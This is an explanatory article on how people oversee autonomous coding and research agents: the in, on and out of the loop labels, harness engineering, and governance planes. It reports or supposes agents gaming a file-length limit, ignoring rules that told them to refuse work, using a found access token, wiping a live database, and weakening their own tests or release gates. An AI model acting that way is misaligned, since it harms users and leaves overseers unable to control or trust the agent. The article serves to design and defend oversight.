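# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of autonomous coding and research agents

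## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Human oversight of autonomous coding and research agents means the ways people direct, check and stop AI systems that write software or run experiments largely by themselves. It is usually described with three labels. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before an action or a result takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by default while people supervise it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while the agent works. Software developers borrowed these labels from control engineering and the debate about autonomous weapons. Their meanings have since shifted, so two people who agree that a system has "a human on the loop" may have quite different systems in mind.

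The problem became common in 2025, when coding agents went from research prototypes to ordinary products. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of projects on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code, had adopted such agents to some extent, although vendors had released most of the products only in 2025.

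### How a coding agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it, the harness, turns it into an agent: it gives the model a list of tools, notices when the model's output contains a request to use one, and carries the request out. Each request is a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and its settings, such as "run this shell command" or "replace these lines in this file". Robbes and colleagues break the cycle into four steps:

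1. The harness sends the model the record of the work so far, which at the start is only the task description.
2. It scans the model's response for tool calls and for a sign that the task is over.
3. If there are tool calls, it runs them, in some set-ups after asking the user for permission.
4. Unless the task is over, it adds the response and the results to the record and starts again.

An agent fixing a bug might repeat this cycle dozens of times. It searches the code, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, gets an error message and edits again.

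The permission prompt belongs to the third step. It shows a person one tool call and asks them to allow or refuse it. For each tool, developers can usually set the harness to always allow it, ask every time or never allow it. A typical configuration lets the agent read files freely, requires approval before it writes to them and bars it from the internet.

When the agent has finished, it often opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for someone to review, instead of changing the shared code directly. Accepting the pull request merges the changes into the main code that everyone on the project works from. Deployment then releases the new version to users, and many teams have the merge trigger it automatically.

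In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani counts memory, permissions, tests and sandboxes (sealed-off environments that limit what a program can touch) as parts of the harness, along with the tools. *The Coming Loop*, a developer's essay of June 2026, describes a second loop that the harness runs around the first to keep a task going past the point where the model alone would have stopped. This matters for oversight because that stopping point used to be the natural moment for a person to check the work.

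A research agent follows the same cycle, but starts from a hypothesis, for example that a small language model will learn faster if training begins with shorter texts. It edits the training program, runs the experiment and measures the result, such as the model's error on texts it has not seen. If the measurement improves, the change stays and the next hypothesis builds on it. The evaluator is the test or measurement that determines whether a result counts as good, and in research it fills much of the role that a reviewer has for a pull request.

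### Two questions that separate the arrangements

A person is in the loop if the agent waits for her by default. The quickest test is to imagine that she goes to lunch. If the agent would carry on without her, she is not in the loop, however closely she was watching before she left.

When an agent keeps working without waiting for approval, a person is on the loop if she can learn of an action, understand it and use a working control to intervene before the damage becomes hard to undo. Otherwise she is out of the loop, even if she has a monitoring screen.

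The time a person has to step in depends on the action. A team can withdraw a faulty release within minutes and lose little, but a command that deletes a database without a backup leaves no time to intervene. The labels therefore fit actions better than products, and asking whether an agent has a human in the loop only makes sense for a specific action.

Neither question measures how well the person decides. Someone who clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it is still in the loop by this definition, because the agent waits for her answer.

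### Where the labels came from

"The loop" originally meant a control loop in engineering. For example, a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person is in such a loop when the signal must pass through them for the cycle to continue.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which people program a computer from time to time and keep receiving information from it, while the computer itself runs the feedback loop that controls the machinery. Supervisory control has two common forms. In one, the machine runs on its own, and a person checks it occasionally and changes its control program where that seems necessary. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction, reports back and waits for the next. A developer who gives a coding agent one task at a time is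 using the second form.

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At the first level the computer offers no help. At the fifth it proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. The border between in the loop and on the loop falls between these two levels, because silence counts as refusal at the fifth and as consent at the sixth. At the seventh level the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at the tenth it decides everything and ignores the person.

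*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single ladder of automation with a separate scale, from fully manual to fully automatic, for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. For a coding agent, these would be reading the files and logs, working out why the program fails, choosing a fix and editing the code. A developer can hand over the reading and diagnosis entirely and still choose the fix herself. A single ladder obscures this distinction because it suggests that a system has one degree of automation and that each step up takes some control away from people. Most discussions of "how autonomous" an agent is also omit the distinction.

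The three labels became familiar as a set through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote *Losing Humanity* (2012) to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The report sorts robotic weapons by human involvement. In-the-loop weapons can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons can do so without any human input. The report quotes the US Air Force, which already expected people to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions.

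Two days after that report, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive uses different terms, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched to the three labels. The current version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the same scheme but replaces "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised".

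| Arrangement | Does the system wait by default? | Can a person intervene in time? | Nearest term in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes, by refusing | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | No | Yes | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | No | No | Autonomous weapon system (the term also covers the supervised kind) |

The last row leaves out a disagreement. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator could override it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision preserved this definition from 2012. The directive draws the line at the first question, whether the system waits, while Human Rights Watch drew it at the second. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" includes weapons that nominally have a human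 on the loop but are "effectively out-of-the-loop" because the supervision is so limited. The same dispute can arise over a lightly supervised coding agent, and both sides can be using their terms correctly.

Two more details of the directive's definitions are useful for software. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is what "in time" means in the second question. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has chosen an individual target or a specific group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. By analogy, a developer who approves one command is in the loop for that command. If she ticks "always allow commands of this type", she has approved a class and is no longer in the loop for later commands in it.

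Operators who supervise air-defence guns can have very little time to intervene. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The military writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, estimated that its operator has half a second to override it, and said that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Germany's Mantis system can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target while an operator "monitors" it. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether that operator could override the system or only watch it.

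US policy on autonomous weapons influenced this vocabulary, but the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in it, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the think tank CSIS published before the policy's 2023 revision. The directive instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether a single operator in charge of a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet that standard, since the directive doesn't specify how many weapons one operator may oversee.

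The definitions are under revision again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the new definition to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update but grants that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive doesn't bind people who use coding agents, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, but software developers have adopted its distinctions.

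In machine learning, "human in the loop" has a separate meaning, which causes a good deal of confusion. It refers to people who help build a model before it is deployed, by labelling examples, correcting its outputs or choosing the data it will learn most from. A company can therefore truthfully say that it trained an agent with humans in the loop even if nobody approves any of the finished agent's actions.

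### The two senses of "on the loop"

In the weapons debate, a person on the loop watches the system while it runs and can intervene. Software developers have recently given the phrase another meaning. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) uses it for a person who builds and maintains the harness, meaning the specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that shape what the agent produces. Most of this work happens before the agent starts and after it stops.

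Sheridan's definition included both roles, since his supervisors program the computer and also keep receiving information from it. In practice, a person can easily have one role without the other. A developer may spend a week on tests, limits and instructions, start the agent in the evening and go to bed. She is on the loop all night in Morris's sense but out of it in the older sense, because no one would notice a bad action before morning. Conversely, an operator at a monitoring desk may be able to halt any of fifty agents but have no authority to change their instructions or tests. He is on the loop as Human Rights Watch understood it, but he cannot remove the cause of a mistake and has to stop it each time it recurs.

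Singer had noticed the same split in the C-RAM, where the human took part in the decision "mainly in the initial programming of the robot". He was criticizing the half-second veto. Developers who advocate working on the harness describe their own role similarly but regard it as progress. Whether they are right depends on how many of the possible failures a person can foresee and guard against in the harness. Someone has to watch for the remaining failures and have enough time to act.

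### One bug fix under each arrangement

Suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes applies a discount twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The shop's automated tests start by emptying the tables of the database they connect to, and an outdated configuration file points them to the live database, which holds the real orders.

With the developer in the loop, the harness stops for her approval before every edit and command. She approves the search and the edit, then gets a prompt for the test run that shows the address of the live database. If she reads it, she refuses, and the orders are safe. The agent sits idle whenever she is in a meeting, so a twenty-minute job can take the afternoon. Once the tests have run on a copy of the database, she reads the pull request line by line, merges it and starts the deployment herself.

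With the developer on the loop, the agent works without asking for approval while she follows a log and has a stop button. This is enough for most of the job, because a bad edit harms nobody while it sits in a separate copy of the code, and she can stop the agent and redirect it. She also has time to step in during deployment if the harness first releases the fix to 5% of customers and gives her half an hour to check their totals before releasing it more widely. If the discount is still wrong, she restores the old version, and the shop has lost a little money.

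The test command, however, empties the tables in under a second. By the time she reads the line in the log, it is too late to stop the command, so she is out of the loop for that action. Only work in Morris's sense could have saved the orders, for instance if she had earlier given the agent a database password that works only on a test copy.

When the developer is out of the loop, she hands over the task at six in the evening and goes home. The harness merges any change that passes the tests and deploys it to every customer. The attraction is that, if all goes well, she finds the job done in the morning and has spent almost no time on it. If the fix is wrong, the shop charges wrong prices all night and she hears about it from customers. The detection delay, the time between an unwanted action and a responsible person learning of it, is then about twelve hours. With a person on the loop, it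 might have been a few minutes. If she were in the loop, she would see the proposed action before it happened, provided she read the prompt.

### Different arrangements in one system

One agent can work under several kinds of oversight, because each action can have its own. For example, a developer might let an agent run any command inside a sandbox, with a log and a stop button, but require a colleague to approve the pull request before anything is merged into the main code. The developer is on the loop for the commands, and her colleague is in the loop for the merge.

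The Pentagon's new rules for its own programmers can produce this combination. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. The requirement applies to the change, so a team could meet it even if its agents had run hundreds of commands unprompted while producing that change.

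Approval at the merge protects the main code, and an attentive reviewer would catch a discount that still applied twice. The reviewer would not have caught the emptied tables, because a pull request shows the lines that the agent proposes to change but little about the commands it ran while writing them. A reviewer could therefore approve a good fix from an agent that had wiped the orders an hour earlier. Similarly, a research team that lets its agent run experiments freely and reviews only the final finding can reject a bad result, but only after the agent has used the computing budget.

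## What changes when people move up from checking actions to setting the rules?

A reviewer who approves a good fix without knowing that the agent has wiped the orders controls which code is accepted but not which commands the agent runs. She controls one layer of what engineers might call a control stack, whose layers, from the bottom up, are the single action, the result, the plan, the harness, the policy and the objective. With each layer up from the single action, a person makes fewer decisions, each decision governs more of the agent's work, and she sees less of that work herself.

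| Layer | What a person decides | How often | What she no longer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether one tool call may run | Dozens of times per task | Where the task as a whole is heading |
| Result | Whether to accept a finished change or finding | A few times a day | The commands that produced it |
| Plan | Whether the proposed steps are the right ones | Once per task, before work starts | Where the code departs from the plan |
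| Harness | Which instructions, tests and workflow the agent gets | Whenever a fault recurs | Most individual plans and results |
| Policy | What agents may do, with what resources, and when they must stop or ask | When a new tool or risk appears | Whether each project's tests are any good |
| Objective | What the work is for and what counts as success | At the start, and when needs change | How the agents do the work |

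One team's figures give a rough sense of scale. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which agents wrote every line. A team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. If each pull request took 50 tool calls, approving every call would have meant 175 prompts per engineer per day. The team also moved beyond checking every result. Its engineers may review pull requests but don't have to, and other agents do nearly all the reviewing.

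*The future of software engineering* (2026), a report from a retreat for senior engineers held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes practitioners who now review the plan instead of the code, because one bad specification can produce a great deal of bad code. Others review only the tests and treat the code as expendable. That works only if the tests exist before the code, since an agent that writes both can write a test that confirms its own mistake.

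A harness shapes how well an agent does a particular kind of work, for instance by telling it to write tests first, while a policy sets limits that apply however well the agent works. For example, a policy might ban reading customers' payment details, and the permissions in each project's harness would enforce the ban. The Utah report suggests sorting code by "blast radius", the damage that would follow if it were wrong. A policy based on this could let automated tests clear an internal tool but require a person to approve safety-critical code, so a decision at a high layer can create decisions at a lower one.

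At the top level, people decide what they want. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a participant at a second retreat, held in Switzerland in June, as saying, "The only thing I don't want to outsource is the acceptance criteria." Acceptance criteria are the conditions under which work counts as finished.

### Morris's argument for changing the harness

The best-known case for moving up is a March 2026 essay by Kief Morris of Thoughtworks. Morris starts with two loops. In the "why" loop, people turn an idea into working software, see how it does and revise the idea. People run this loop because they are the ones who want the software. The "how" loop produces what is needed along the way, such as code, tests and infrastructure. It contains smaller loops: one for a whole feature, one for each piece of the feature and an innermost one for writing and testing code.

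People could keep the "why" loop and leave the whole "how" loop to agents, which is roughly what developers mean by "vibe coding". Morris argues that messy code still affects users, even though they never see it and notice only whether the software works, runs fast and keeps their data private. Agents take longer to understand messy code and are more likely to get stuck repeating themselves, so the software takes more time and money to build.

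Alternatively, people could inspect every line of code in the innermost loop. Morris grants that a developer can sometimes fix in seconds a fault that an agent repeatedly fails to fix. But agents write code faster than people can inspect it, so inspection becomes the bottleneck. He suspects that this partly explains why studies of developers' productivity with AI give mixed results.

Morris models his preferred arrangement on an earlier change in software development. Teams used to finish a program and then hand it to testers. When developers began to write and run tests as they worked, they found faults sooner and the process sped up. Morris expects agents to benefit similarly if people tell them what good work looks like and give them the means to check their own.

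He therefore distinguishes the two roles by what a person does when she dislikes what the agent produced. Someone in the loop fixes the result, by editing it or telling the agent what to correct, while someone on the loop changes the harness so that it produces better results from then on.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used agents to move Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, to Rust. About two minutes after he set them to work on 1,448 files, one agent ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another brought changes back and a third discarded them, undoing one another's work. Sumner had the workflow rewritten to forbid such commands and let the agents carry on. Repairing the affected files by hand would have left the cause in place. However, the new rule was an instruction that an agent could still disobey, and enforcing it would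 take a limit that the agent cannot edit.

Lopopolo's team made the same move more slowly. Its engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code from the agents. They then wrote their standards into the project as mechanical rules and had agents check regularly for violations. Both accounts come from employees of companies that sell coding agents, and neither had a comparison group, so they show that working on the harness is feasible but are weak evidence of how much better it is. The Swiss retreat report describes a more direct comparison, an experiment in which agents resolved fewer than half of the structural flaws in some code when they got ordinary automated warnings, and roughly 90% when the harness translated those warnings into step-by-step instructions. That is one practitioner's result, but it fits Morris's claim that a better harness can replace many corrections.

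Morris's next step is for agents to improve the harness too. People give them test results, performance measurements, records of what users did and commercial results, and the agents recommend changes. At first, a person considers each recommendation. Later, the agents add recommendations to the team's list of work, and eventually they score each one for risk, cost and benefit so the team can have those with certain scores applied automatically. Morris concedes that this "might look a lot like humans out of the loop". He suspects it will happen for standard, frequently repeated work once further improvements bring little benefit. He argues that the result would still be better than vibe coding because the harness would keep improving the software. He may be right about quality, but that doesn't show that anyone is still supervising the agents.

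### The comparison with management

Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* argues that organisations solved a similar problem long ago. Managers can't check everything their staff do, so they set objectives and boundaries, design the organisation and step in when something exceptional happens.

The article explains why this is necessary with a law from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that "only variety can absorb variety", where variety means the number of different states a system can be in. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on can't cool a room on a hot day. A person who handles every code change individually needs a response to each of the many things that agents can get wrong, and the agents produce changes faster than she can think of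 responses.

She can narrow the gap by reducing the variety that reaches her, for example by replacing 200 daily logs with a dashboard that alerts her only if a measure of success drops below 98%. She can also increase her own influence, for example by writing security standards once in a file that every agent reads.

Both methods depend on her understanding how the agents work, and that understanding goes out of date. Thoughtworks therefore borrows the "Go See" practice from lean manufacturing, in which managers visit the factory floor. In its example, a developer picks three complex pull requests at random each week and reviews them in depth. She might find that the agent has chosen a way of storing data that passes every test but will be too slow once the product grows.

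The comparison with management is weaker in one respect. Managing by exception works partly because employees speak up about problems that no rule anticipated. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, points out that a coding agent has no social accountability, no memory of the organisation and no sense that "we don't do it that way here". In an example from the Utah report, an agent complied with an automated 500-line limit on files by making the lines longer. Employees game targets too, but a manager can usually count on some of them to object to such a workaround.

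Thoughtworks also uses the term "middle loop" for supervising agents. Developers have long distinguished an inner loop of writing, testing and debugging code from an outer loop of reviewing, releasing and monitoring it. As agents take over the inner loop, someone has to direct them and evaluate and correct their output, which is work that sits between the two loops. According to the Utah report, this work requires skill at dividing problems into agent-sized tasks and recognising plausible but wrong results.

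Annie Vella, who studied how 158 professional engineers used AI, calls this "supervisory engineering work". Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, cautions that her research ended in April 2025, before models became much better at programming, though he thinks the improvement has only accelerated the shift. One of her findings suggests that people may not move up automatically. The time engineers saved on writing code didn't go into design. They reported spending less time on nearly all of the six tasks in the study, including design, according to an excerpt from her post in Conffab's *The Middle Loop* (2026).

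Morris treats the middle loop as similar to his own idea. By his test, though, much of that work is still in the loop, because an engineer who evaluates and corrects an agent's output is fixing the result. A team can therefore spend all its time supervising agents and never improve the harness.

### Forty pull requests a day

To see what the move gains and loses, suppose agents open 40 pull requests a day for an online shop, and 10% of them lack an authorization check, the code that verifies that a logged-in user may see the record she asks for. Without this check, a customer could read a stranger's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The agents would open four faulty pull requests a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days.

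A reviewer in the loop doesn't know which four are faulty, so she has to check all 40. If she spends five minutes checking each one and another ten correcting each fault she finds, the job takes about four hours a day. If she notices 90% of the faults, eight a month still get into the main code.

On the loop, she writes one test instead. It requests another customer's record from every web address the shop answers, and fails if the shop returns one. An agent that omits the check then gets an error message and adds the check before anyone looks at the code. If the test takes her eight hours to write, it will have saved her that much time after two days.

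But the test covers only web addresses. If a quarter of the faults are elsewhere, such as in a program that emails reports overnight, one faulty pull request gets through each day, or 20 a month, more than double the number that got past the reviewer. The test saves time either way, but it makes the shop safer only if it covers a larger share of the faults than she would have caught. Her 90% is a generous estimate for someone who reads 40 pull requests a day. It could easily be 60%, in which case the test would catch more. According to the Swiss retreat report, nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Most teams are probably choosing between a reviewer and a test without knowing what share of the faults either would catch.

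Even a test that covered every route would miss some faults. A check may apply the wrong rule, turning other customers away but letting every warehouse employee read the invoices. If nobody wrote down that warehouse staff shouldn't see them, no test will cover that case. Böckeler says no automated check can establish correctness when people haven't specified what they want. The reviewer, while looking for missing authorization checks, would also have noticed other problems, such as a discount that applied twice.

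The two methods also fail differently. Her eight misses are scattered, whereas the test lets through the same kind of fault every day until someone extends it. Extending it stops all faults of that kind, so the number that get through depends largely on how quickly she finds the gap.

She could use some of the four hours she saved each day to look for the gap. If she spends one hour reading 12 of the 40 pull requests, chosen at random, she has a 30% chance of picking the faulty one that passed the test. Because she overlooks one fault in ten, she would take about four working days on average to find the gap. If she read three random pull requests a week, as in the Thoughtworks example, she would take about 15 weeks, and 75 faulty changes would have been merged by then. She could find it sooner by concentrating on code that handles customer data, but only if she already suspected the gap was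 there.

### Moved up, or left?

Morris's test doesn't separate a person on the loop from one who has left. The earlier definition of "on the loop" does so for a single action, but someone who supervises through a harness for months also has to keep the rules sound. The following four conditions are a proposal for that longer-lasting role, with no standing as an industry standard:

1. She has evidence about the work that doesn't come only from the agent. Otherwise she is supervising the agent's account of itself.
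2. She can change the rules, including the tests and the limits on what the agent may do.
3. She can stop the agent before the damage becomes hard to undo.
4. She has the competence and the time to use both of these powers.

If any of the four is missing, she has left the loop, at least for the harms that the missing one would have let her prevent. Leaving may be reasonable for a throwaway prototype, but it becomes dangerous when the team still counts on her to catch mistakes.

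The second condition can fail for organisational reasons. Participants at the Swiss retreat agreed that harnesses need an owner but did not agree on who it should be. If a central team owns the harness, the developers who see the faults may have to file a request and wait. The fourth condition can fail even for an expert, because starting more agents is easy but, as Osmani warns, it doesn't give a person more attention to supervise them.

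#### A dashboard nobody reads

The developer in the Thoughtworks example can stay in the loop without ever opening her dashboard, as long as alerts reach her and she acts on them. If the alerts go to a channel that everyone has muted, she fails the fourth condition and, in practice, the third, because she has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it.

Even a working alert can miss serious faults. If each of the 200 daily logs records one check, an alert that fires when the success rate drops below 98% won't be triggered by four failures a day, even if all four are missing authorization checks. Serious faults therefore need their own alerts, while averages are suitable for faults that each do little harm.

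A dashboard that shows no problems for months is hard to interpret. Böckeler asks whether checks that never fire indicate high quality or poor detection. The team can find out by planting a known fault and seeing whether anybody responds. It should also ask who designed the dashboard. Agents wrote both the dashboard definitions and the product's tests for Lopopolo's team. To meet the first condition, a similar team would need evidence from another source, such as user complaints or its own hands-on trials.

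#### An unattended overnight run

Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that during the Bun rewrite, agents fixed errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while Sumner and his team slept. Nobody was watching during those hours, yet the run arguably still counts as overseen by humans.

The evidence came partly from the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Later, the agents had to satisfy the test suite of about a million checks that Bun's team had used before the rewrite. Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun himself, could change the workflow at any time. Gergely thinks repeating the exercise would require a very strong test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well.

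The third condition is the difficult one. Nobody could have stopped the agents at three in the morning, but the new code didn't replace the old until Sumner merged it, so he could reject a bad edit the next morning. Gergely estimates that the 11-day rewrite cost $165,000 at list prices. If spending was even, a wasted night would have cost about $7,000, which is a recoverable loss. If the agents had held the password to a live database, the run would have failed the condition.

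Lopopolo's agents also work on single tasks for six hours or more, often at night, and often merge their own changes. He argues that when agents produce so much, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This argument is plausible for a test version used mostly by colleagues, but much less so for a shop's checkout.

#### Harness changes applied above a score

The last stage of Morris's plan, automatic approval of harness changes, is the hardest to pass. For example, an agent might recommend removing the authorization test because it is slow and often blocks pull requests. If the agent rates the risk as low and the benefit as high, and the score clears the threshold, the harness drops the test. More pull requests then pass, and the team's success rate rises. The approval is based on the agent's own argument, and the success rate that should have exposed the mistake makes the change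 look like an improvement.

The team can still restore the test when it finds out. But at 40 pull requests a day, a week's delay would let about 15 faulty changes that the test would have blocked into the main code, and restoring the test doesn't remove them. So whether the third condition holds depends on how soon somebody notices. The fourth condition also becomes harder to meet over time, because after a few hundred unread changes there may be nobody who knows what the harness contains.

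Some of the teams discussed at the Swiss retreat let agents do most of the work of updating the harness without giving up control. The agents reflect on failed sessions and propose changes, and people periodically prune and simplify the harness. A team that wants more automation could automatically apply changes that only add checks, and have a person approve any change that removes or weakens a check or alters the scoring. Extra checks can contradict each other and slow the agents down, but the team will notice a blocked pull request much sooner than a missing test.

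## How is the policy kept out of the agent's reach?

Requiring a person's approval before anyone removes a test does little good if the agent can edit the file that contains the requirement. Designers of agent systems therefore separate the governance plane from the execution plane, where the agent works. The governance plane holds the policy, approves or denies requests, keeps the records and can stop the agent. The agent can send requests to it but can't change it.

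The idea comes from computer networks. A router forwards each packet of data by looking up its destination in a table, which an ordinary packet can't change. Engineers call this forwarding the data plane. The control plane fills in the table, using the operator's settings and information from other routers. Operators guard the control plane more closely than the data plane because a wrong entry in the table misdirects every later packet to that destination, which does more harm than losing a single packet.

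For agents, tool calls are like the packets and the policy is like the table. The comparison fails in two ways. An agent tends to try again after a refusal, whereas a packet dropped by a router is gone. Agents also edit files as part of their work, and the settings that control software releases are often files in the same project as the code.

### Patches and approval gates

*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) applies the networking distinction between data plane and control plane to the automated pipelines that test and release code changes. Data-plane authority covers local interventions in one run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers changes to the pipeline's configuration, deployment policy and approval gates.

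An agent uses data-plane authority when it corrects the online shop's discount calculation, and control-plane authority when it lowers the number of approvals a release needs from two to one. A mistake in the discount patch affects one release, but lowering the approval requirement weakens the review of every later release.

Barnes and colleagues use the term "authority transfer" for when people delegate operational decisions to agents under stated constraints and with some means of recourse. They think designing this transfer is a more important problem than making agents better at repairs.

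A review of research prototypes and products from companies including GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google found that agents work mainly in the data plane. Repairnator, for example, watches for failed builds, writes a patch and submits it as a pull request for a person to review. No system in the review let an agent change deployment policies, approval gates or workflow definitions without human approval. Safety came mostly from the surrounding infrastructure, such as pull requests and repository permissions, and hardly at all from guarantees about the agents themselves.

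The survey was illustrative and relied partly on vendors' documentation, so it may have missed things companies do privately. Lopopolo's agents at OpenAI, which often merge their own changes, already go further than the products it describes. However, merging a change through the required checks is still different from altering those checks.

Barnes and colleagues worry that control will pass to agents gradually. A team might let an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, then adjust the thresholds for deployment. Each extension looks reasonable by itself, but together they give the agent control of the release process. Morris's last stage, in which harness changes that score above a certain level take effect automatically, would be one such extension.

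### Instructed rules and enforced rules

Most developers give an agent its rules in a text file, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the model's input. Sumner's ban on certain commands during the Bun rewrite was an instruction of this kind. So is the rule in autoresearch, a program for automated experiments, that the agent may edit only one of three files. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) states that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but has no mechanism to prevent it. An enforced rule is part of software that checks the agent's request and can refuse to carry it out.

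*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of such files with 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 projects. Overall, agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never.

The rules that matter most for safety may be among the least followed. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects with rules about AI-written contributions. Compliance with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, varied by agent. None of the four agents ever followed rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person, though the samples were small enough that the true compliance rate could be above 10%. The agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, so much of the failure may come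 from not reading the rules.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a 278-word rules file with an enforced gate, a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. With the gate in place, one of three agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt. With no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

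This shows that the gate worked on the few attempts it met. It doesn't show that the file was useless, because a script error meant Dhuri never ran the rules file without the gate at three of the four boundaries. One result suggests that the file helped. In all five runs without the file, an agent used an access token it had found. With the file, the token never reached the service, although the gate had to stop one attempt.

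Instructions can also do harm. The file contained one rule to protect against duplicate requests and another to do exactly what the task asked, and the two conflicted. One agent followed the first rule, and its score on hidden tests dropped from 99% to 68%.

Enforcement depends on where the policy check runs. If it runs inside the agent's own program, an agent that can write code may be able to change it. Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish enforced compliance from voluntary compliance, in which the agent consults the policy software but could skip this step, so the check is closer to an instruction.

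### The parts of a governance plane

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) lists what the governance plane should contain. The paper is a design proposal with some much more speculative aims, and it reports no implementation, but the list is a practical way to check whether a real system has left any of these items within the agent's reach.

| Part | What it does | What could happen if the agent controlled it |
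|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Checks requests against signed, versioned rules and denies whatever no rule allows | The agent could give itself access to the live database |
| Resource limiter | Caps computing, time, storage, network use and spending | A stuck agent could raise its own budget and run all weekend |
| Credential broker | Issues access keys that cover one narrow job and soon expire | A key for one release could still work months later |
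| Protected evaluator | Judges results by hidden tests and fixed criteria | The agent could pass by weakening a test |
| Tamper-evident log | Records decisions so that later alterations show | The record of a failed release could disappear |
| Rollback | Keeps the last version known to work and can restore it | A faulty version could overwrite the good one |
| Separate stop channel | Stops the agent by a route that doesn't depend on it | The stop command might never take effect |

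The account that runs the agent must not have permission to administer any of these parts. For high-risk systems, Yang would put the parts on a separate computer. If a rule is missing, a credential has expired or the log is incomplete, the system refuses the request, which engineers call failing closed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides a similar "governance control plane" into seven functions, including enforcement, evaluation, a "budget and breaker", and adaptation. Yang's list has no separate part for adaptation, although somebody has to change the rules as the work changes.

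### One tool call, from proposal to record

Suppose the agent has fixed the discount and asks to release the new version to 5% of the shop's customers. The shop's policy allows a release only if the tests pass and a person approves it. The steps below mostly follow the design in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026).

1. **Proposal.** The model produces a tool call naming the version and the share of customers. The governance plane rewrites it in a standard form, so that "prod" and "production" can't lead to different decisions, and discards the agent's explanation of why the release is a good idea. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes.
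2. **Policy decision.** The policy engine considers the action, the rules and the current state of the system, including the test results. It can permit, defer or deny. The tests have passed but nobody has approved the release, so it defers.
3. **Approval.** The developer approves. Her approval doesn't start the release. It becomes part of the system's state, and the engine evaluates the request again. If a colleague has frozen all releases in the meantime, the second decision can be a denial.
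4. **Enforcement.** If the engine permits the release, it issues a signed permit tied to the hash. The release service rejects any request without a matching permit, so the agent can't use a permit for 5% of customers to release to all of them.
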